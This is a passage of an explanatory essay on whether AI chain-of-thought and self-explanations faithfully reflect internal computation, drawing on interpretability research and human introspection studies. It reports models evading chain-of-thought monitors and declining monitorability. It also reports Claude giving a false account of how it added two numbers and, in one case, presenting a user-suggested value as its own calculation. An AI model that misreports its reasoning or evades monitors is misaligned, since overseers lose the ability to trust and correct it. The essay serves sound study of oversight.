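If the first two methods identify the answer long before the monitor can, the text is lagging behind the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They measured how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose through the chain, and took the difference between the two rates. A difference of zero means both improved at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, but only 0.012 on the much harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the two benchmarks differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

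One of the easier questions asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about printing an item in Python 3, by contrast, the probe at first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at around the 38th step, when the text noted the difference between the versions.

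Changes of direction in the text carry some information. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easier questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking together occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout, and 0.045 per step otherwise. But Boppana and colleagues could not find a consistent order between the internal change and the written one. The written change seemed to come after the internal one in some cases and before it in others, and the results varied with the size of the window.

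The word "performative" suggests a deliberate show, which the experiment does not establish. A person who is 90% sure of an answer might also go through the options before committing. But the extra text seldom affected the result. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of the original performance. An auditor reading the whole chain would see a careful comparison of four options but could not tell that it had not affected the answer.

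In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could generally read the answer more accurately at the start of the chain in larger models, although results were similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same lag in nine open models on seven sets of problems. They estimated internal commitment from the probability that the model's intermediate layers gave the correct answer, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Most of the detected mismatches came after the internal estimate had stabilised, while the model was still writing. Replacing text of this kind left accuracy essentially unchanged.

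The agreement figure is rough because the text counts as reaching the answer as soon as the correct answer appears in it, even if the model is only listing possibilities. The replacement test is stronger evidence because it does not require deciding when the written reasoning settles on an answer.

### Which steps readers think matter

An auditor who cannot test every line has to choose which lines to examine. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text helps with that choice. They begin with two steps from one solution to a geometry problem that read almost alike. The first raises a possible error in setting up the problem, and the second raises a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect on the probability of reaching the model's eventual answer, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from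 about 52% to about 94%.

To obtain such figures, the researchers stop the chain at a given point, let the model finish it 50 times and count how many of the completions reach the original final answer. They repeat this with the next step included. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is the difference:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*V* is the probability that the model reaches the answer from the text so far, *s*, and *Q* is the probability once it has also written the next step, *a*. A step counts as consequential if the researchers are at least 95% sure that it changes the probability by more than ten percentage points.

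By this standard, few steps are consequential. Language models acting as judges identified these steps somewhat better than a simple baseline did, and larger judges did better, but all scored well below the best score possible given the noise in the estimates. A judge trained for the task did fairly well on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on those that ended in a right one. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, who might do better, but auditors increasingly use language models for this task.

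A step can have a low advantage and still be necessary. Suppose a model always multiplies 24% by 30% in its next line. Writing that line adds nothing to the probability of the right answer, because every alternative continuation contains it too. Yet deleting the multiplication from all of them might make the answer wrong. The measure identifies the points where the solution could have gone another way, which helps explain why this run ended as it did, but it does not identify every step the answer needs.

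Du and colleagues also found that larger models did better mainly because they were more often likely to answer correctly from the start. Across three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of solutions with a better-than-even chance of success at every step rose from 25% to 39%. Turning on the smallest model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes a much longer chain, raised that share from 24% to 61%. But on hard competition problems, nearly every solution contained at least one consequential step.

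### When a model cannot do without writing

Defenders of the chain of thought can accept nearly all of this. The text matters least on easy questions, which the model could answer at once, and an auditor may care more about hard ones. A model passes each token through its layers in a fixed order, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps in one pass. A result that appears in the last layers can return to the first ones only if the model writes it into the text. Any calculation with too many successive steps for one pass must therefore go partly through the text.

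According to Du and colleagues' summary, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform the task. METR's experiments with clues that a model had to decipher also suggest this, as do Lanham's algebra questions, DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA-Diamond and the higher mediation index for longer arithmetic.

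The findings of Li and colleagues fit this pattern less well. A chain of thought often improved accuracy most on problems where the text and the internal estimate agreed least about timing. A chain with low agreement could still have supplied a necessary step early, then continued for many lines after the answer was settled. But an auditor cannot assume that every part of a useful chain contributed to the answer.

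Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can also be incomplete, because the model has to write out only the steps it cannot do internally. It can still omit an influence that requires no such steps, like most of the planted hints.

### How much models can do without writing

The argument depends on a limit that moves as models improve. Researchers can measure this limit by giving a model problems, allowing it no written steps, and estimating how long a person would need for the hardest ones it solves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such measurements in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the study solved problems that would take about six minutes at most.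 Both times are estimates of difficulty in mathematics.

A second group arrived at a similar range from a broader set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without a chain of thought are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, though anything from eight minutes to an hour is possible. The range is wide partly because the tests have become too easy, with Astra scoring at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The group's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

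OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that a model reasons better without written steps when its perplexity before later training is lower, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability, OpenAI's term for a model's ability to shape its chain of thought to instructions. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

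Developers pursue better text prediction when they build a stronger base model, so this trend will be hard to avoid. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its internal values through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can take more successive steps before it has to write anything down, which directly weakens the argument from necessity.

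A model that can work without writing may still write just as informatively in ordinary use, but OpenAI also tested Astra's monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Comparing outputs of similar length matters because *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so a model could score worse just by writing less.

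The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025 that this kind of oversight might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affected it. OpenAI's chief scientist was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. AISI had also expected some decline, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

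AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The outlook is worse for auditing individual decisions. A clerk might need only a few minutes to decide on a phone contract like CK's. Competition mathematics is a poor guide to how hard a model would find that work, but a leading model may already be able to make a decision of this size without writing anything down. A causal account of the decision would then have to come from the computation inside the model.

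## Adding 36 and 59: a model's account compared with its internal computation

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, and every step is correct. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model had computed the sum differently (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

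The researchers compared this account with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "this number ends in 6". Editing the text cannot test the account, because the model had already answered when it wrote the explanation.

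### Two paths to 95

In the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path deals with the approximate size of the numbers. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a second feature, for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The second feature activates a third, for a sum near 92.

The other path computes only the last digit of the sum, but does so exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

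The estimate of 92 is three too low, but it is close enough to give the right answer. The nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Any estimate that is off by less than five will identify the right number once the last digit is known. Neither path carries a 1, but the tens digit is still correct because the estimate is based on both full numbers.

This description simplifies the graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, distinguish a third path of intermediate precision. They also explain why the model needs features for pairs of endings, when a feature that responded directly to the sum would seem simpler. A feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Let *f* be the contribution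 of the first digit and *g* that of the second, and set the threshold at zero. The feature must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3:

*f*(1) + *g*(4) > 0 and *f*(2) + *g*(3) > 0

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives:

[*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)] > 0

At least one of the two brackets must be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step whose features respond to narrower combinations, and Lindsey and colleagues compare these features to a lookup table.

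The feature for a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no addition problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two nines, the prediction changed to 1998.

### What Claude's explanation got wrong

Claude's explanation is valid and plausible. Its first step is partly accurate, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9, but the carried 1 and the sum 3 + 5 + 1 have no counterpart in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also computed a graph for the conversation in which they asked for the explanation and found the same kinds of features behind the 95, so the difference in prompts doesn't explain the mismatch.

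The researchers had asked how the model got 95. Its reply is a sound justification of that answer but a mostly false account of how the model reached it.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through automatic adjustments to its weights, so the method it describes may differ from the one it uses. This one example cannot establish whether models ever have access to their own internal states. Other experiments test that more directly.

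### How researchers build the graph

Claude is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information at each position using units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret.

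Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using features. Training penalised inaccurate reproduction and heavy use of features, so only a small fraction of the features are active at any moment. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The researchers substitute these for the neurons and call the result a replacement model.

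The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Matching the original was harder here than on ordinary text because the test excluded tokens that the original had predicted with at least 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original model's values. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms.

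The strength of each arrow in the graph is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. A source with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The contributions to a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing only 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. The researchers then label each feature by reading examples of text that activate it, and group features that play similar roles. A box labelled "the sum is near 92" therefore depends partly on human judgement.

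### Testing the two paths

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues set the activity of each selected feature in Claude itself to the negative of its original value.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Claude then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the two paths are separate than they are for any exact rule about what happens when one fails.

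Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect, disrupting the estimate and leaving the last-digit path alone.

Some of these checks are less informative than others because the procedure holds some internal values fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final output, which are not guaranteed in this way.

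### When the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from those successes, and they say that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor who has to explain a particular disputed decision cannot choose a prompt on which the method works.

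One published success resembles the planted-hint experiments. The model had to compute the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model presented 0.8 as its calculated value for the cosine, and 0.8 times 5 is 4. In the graph, the model worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's working ended at those instead.

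The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find in this case, and they acknowledge that an audit would be harder without one. The graph also could not show why the model used the hint. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so researchers can use it to trace information that moves from one position to another, but not to explain why the model moved it. It is also hard to use the method to explain why something did not happen, because it traces only active features.

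Each graph takes considerable work because researchers have to interpret its features one by one. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method of grouping features that worked well enough in every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. Each graph also explains only one token, so a full account of a hundred-token answer would need a hundred graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the task by tracing only selected tokens in a chain of thought and building a compact graph for each sentence.

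The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that favoured years later than the one in the sentence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found that the most influential feature favoured large numbers without clearly adjusting to the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in '90. Goodfire considers the method broadly validated because it found relevant features, but those features did not divide the computation the way the neurons did.

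A readable explanation is also weak evidence by itself. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The experiments on the 6 and the 9 partly do this, since a wrong diagram would be unlikely to predict which half of the answer changes.

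### Numbers as positions on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open-weight models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In all three, the internal values for a number resemble a helix. A straight line represents the number's size, and the number also has a position on several circles, each of which repeats after a fixed period. For a number *a* and a circle of period *T*, that position is:

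cos(2π*a* ÷ *T*), sin(2π*a* ÷ *T*)

The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, 36 and 96 share a position because both end in 6. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds the angles, as if moving the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

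To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted internal values for the right number. Inserting the model's own values for that number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Values calculated from the helix, which needs only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, while values from a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses about the number when adding.

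Kantamneni and Tegmark also located the main stages of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together at the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. How the middle layers combine the two helices is still unknown. They suspect the model uses a standard trigonometric identity, cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not isolate that calculation.

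### August plus six months

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. For 6 + 8, the model works out several smaller sums in parallel:

- With period 2, both numbers become 0, and the sum is 0.
- With period 5, they become 1 and 3, and the sum is 4.
- With period 10, they remain 6 and 8, and the sum is 14, which becomes 4.

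These three results fit 14, but they also fit 4, 24 and every other number ending in 4. The model needs something like the circle of period 100 to tell these numbers apart. Neighbouring numbers are very close together on that circle, and Goodfire suggests that the smaller circles compensate for this imprecision, though it calls the matter an open question.

The model uses the same mechanism to work out which month comes six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the paper behind Goodfire's article, identifies 28 neurons that perform the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

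Goodfire tested the mechanism by changing the sum on all the circles at once, which changed the predicted month. The researchers had to make the circles many times their normal size to get this effect, and they call their account compelling but incomplete. An exaggerated intervention can show that the model is able to use these values, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at normal strength.

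A model can have an identifiable mechanism for addition and still get sums wrong. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on month problems with sums up to 96. The model got every problem right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of problems right overall.

### Do the accounts agree?

The accounts agree on the main point that each model works out partial answers in parallel and combines them, and none includes a carried 1. The circle of period 10 would supply the last digit, as Claude's exact path does, while the circle of period 100 and the straight line could supply the approximate size.

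Much of the remaining difference comes from what the researchers chose to describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while Lindsey and colleagues describe what individual features detect. A feature for sums ending in 5 could get its information from one part of a circle, which would make the accounts compatible. These experiments don't show that Claude's features work this way.

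The models themselves may also differ. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, and suggested that a different kind of MLP layer may be the reason. They also noted that Gemma 2 9B receives each digit as a separate token, so it needs extra steps to combine them into a number. Even a single model could use the helix alongside other methods. An auditor cannot assume that an explanation of how one model adds will be true of another.

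### A small transformer that does carry the 1

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, instead built a model small enough to understand completely. It only adds five-digit numbers, and it has two layers with three attention heads each and a vocabulary of 14 symbols.

Quirke and colleagues call such a model "known-good" if researchers understand its algorithm and the parts that carry it out, they have identified and tested every kind of edge case, and the model makes at most one error in a million predictions.

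Sums with long chains of carries are the hard cases. In 44444 + 55556, the carry from the last digits passes through every column and gives 100000. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must account for this carry before it writes the first digit. An earlier one-layer model was about 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns.

The two-layer model first classifies each pair of digits by its sum. A pair that adds up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and a pair that adds up to 8 or less never does. A pair that adds up to 9 produces a carry only when it receives one from the column to its right. The model then combines these classifications to determine the carry for every column.

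In 00036 + 00059, the ones column adds up to 15 and produces a carry. The tens column adds up to 8, or 9 with the carry, so it produces no carry. Claude's explanation of its own addition would be a fairly faithful account of this much simpler model.

Quirke and colleagues traced the algorithm to 36 nodes, where a node is the work of one attention head or MLP layer at one token position. They checked each node's role by replacing its output with an average and measuring how much worse the model performed. Two earlier hypotheses about the algorithm had failed such tests. The final account is thorough, but "verified" here means supported by experiments. They did not prove the model correct. There are ten billion possible questions, so an error rate of one in a million would still allow about 10,000 wrong answers.

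The same standard would be much harder to meet for a large language model, even for a single ability. Mathematicians know exactly what addition requires, so Quirke and colleagues could list the edge cases in advance. No comparable list exists for judging a customer's creditworthiness or summarising a contract. A general model also uses the same parts for many purposes, as Goodfire's 28 neurons illustrate.

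Quirke and colleagues ran into this second problem as soon as they added subtraction. They copied the verified addition model into a larger one and trained it on both operations. In one such model, 42 of the 48 copied nodes were used in addition and 40 in subtraction with a positive answer, so at least 34 were used in both. Accuracy fell when the researchers tried to keep the copied parts unchanged. The combined models were very accurate, but the researchers reported only progress towards making them known-good.

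### Reading the neurons directly

Anthropic's researchers used a replacement model because they considered the original neurons too hard to interpret. Some newer work disputes this. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons themselves in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), and found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on one grammar task.

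In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence against neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

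Some neurons look confusing only because researchers have concentrated on what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

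Reading neurons directly would remove the need for a replacement model and avoid the errors that come from replacing the MLP layers. It could also save much of the manual labelling. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart. In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and used the descriptions to simulate them, which undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

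Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts (specialised parts) of one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In a large model, though, even a small share is many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person working nonstop would need 33 days to go through those 286,000 neurons for one token.

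The model needs that many MLP neurons to keep its predictions accurate in general, but a particular answer may depend on far fewer. An auditor would still have to find them and explain the attention patterns, which a list of MLP neurons leaves out. As testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the companies that make closed models knows whether these techniques work on those models' architectures.

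The more immediate use may be searching for specific problems, which can succeed without a complete account of any single answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

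Better tools for reading neurons would make a false explanation like Claude's easier to catch, but no more accurate. Claude learned to explain addition from text people wrote, and people's explanations of their own thinking also need checking.

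## Asking people for their reasons: experiments on human introspection

Psychologists have tested people's explanations much as researchers test a chain of thought. They change something that affects a decision and see whether the person mentions it. The best-known tests appear in *Telling More Than We Can Know* by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one of them, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

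Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments. They used it, along with many other results, to argue that people have little or no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Introspection here means reporting an internal state by accessing it, not by inferring it from outward behaviour.

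### Missed influences and imagined ones

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered quick questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide".

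When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. If 20 of 100 students who had seen the cue said "Tide", compared with 10 of 100 who had not, the cue accounts for about ten answers. If four students reported its influence, the ratio is 40%. This ratio is the disclosure rate from the hint experiments, corrected for chance. Across the eight cues it ranged from 0 to 244%, so for at least one cue, far more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected.

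People also credited the wrong cause in a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. They had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Once people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

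People sometimes reported an influence where there was none. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

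These studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected mistakes. They acknowledge this, and add that their own predictions of what would influence the participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Reasons that anyone could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may simply have considered why people enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies were not there. The answer may well be right, but only because a common theory happens to fit the case. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, which described the method taught in schools, could have a similar origin.

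If this is how people arrive at their reasons, a stranger with a short description of the situation should do about as well. Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this with an application for a job as a crisis counsellor. Different versions of the application varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed what the effects would be. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

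| Rating | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

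The standard is good, but the experiment is weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, and averages cannot show whether the people most influenced by the applicant's looks were also the ones who reported that influence. A later reanalysis of these data reported clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

### Why an inferred reason feels like an observation

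People have private knowledge of things such as what they are attending to, how they feel and what they intend. Nisbett and Wilson call these things "content" and distinguish them from the process that produced them. One of their acquaintances said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's name.

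A person can therefore know what they decided but only infer why, and easily mistake the inference for private knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be most confident in their explanations when there are few possible causes and those causes are noticeable and plausible, even if they had no effect. People rarely discover this mistake in everyday life. An insomniac who blames stress can usually find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during a stressful week, he can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

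The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues saw an extreme case in patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one test, they showed a chicken claw to the half that controlled the patient's speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The patient pointed to a picture of a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The speaking half had not seen the snow, but the patient readily explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. A sincere but false account of one's own reasons or memories is called confabulation. The test shows that a person can explain an action fluently without access to its cause, though such patients are a poor guide to how often other people do so.

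### Defending a choice they had not made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work. They proposed to fill the gap with a method they had introduced the year before, which could establish that a particular person's explanation was false. The older studies could seldom do this because they mostly compared groups.

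*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the first face-to-face experiment. The 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of these pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

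The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switched trials. People noticed the switch immediately in 46 of them, or 13%. Including every switch that people identified, or might have identified, in later interviews raised the figure to no more than 26%. Even people who had unlimited time and saw less similar faces noticed no more than 27% of the switches as they happened.

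Many of the others gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong photograph. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked the dark hair. A few fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the wrong photograph looked solemn. Raters who did not know which trials were switched found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and switched choices. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment of this kind to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the switch.

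A reader of these transcripts would have had little chance of spotting the false explanations by tone. But the result doesn't prove that people also invented their reasons for the unswitched choices, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues call a "radical reading". Someone holding a photograph may take "Why did you choose her?" as a request to say what is attractive about the face in front of them.

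The test for whether a person noticed a switch also matters. Some psychologists argue that people should count as unaware only if they fail the most sensitive test, such as being asked after every trial whether a switch took place. Johansson and colleagues accept that such a test would probably have revealed more detections, and they think most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if told to look for them. But they wanted to know what happens when people have no reason to be suspicious, as is the case when most people explain most decisions.

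People also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people rejected, with very high confidence, an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. People can therefore be wrong about what they decided as well as why, at least for quick decisions with little at stake.

### Did the position of the stockings matter to the shoppers?

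Newell and Shanks (2014) review the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions and argue that much of it rests on poor measures of awareness. The stockings are a good example, because position may have affected choices through a process that shoppers could have described. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and keeps the latest one unless it seems worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, she will end up with the one on the far right. She could truthfully say that she compared them and found nothing better, and correctly deny preferring things on the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that a habit of "shopping around" might explain the effect.

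*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics have wrongly treated the psychological causes of the decision process, rather than the process itself, as the target of introspection. If so, the shopper's account could be faithful but still incomplete, because she did not know that a different arrangement of the table would have led her to choose a different pair. An auditor looking for bias needs to know about the arrangement.

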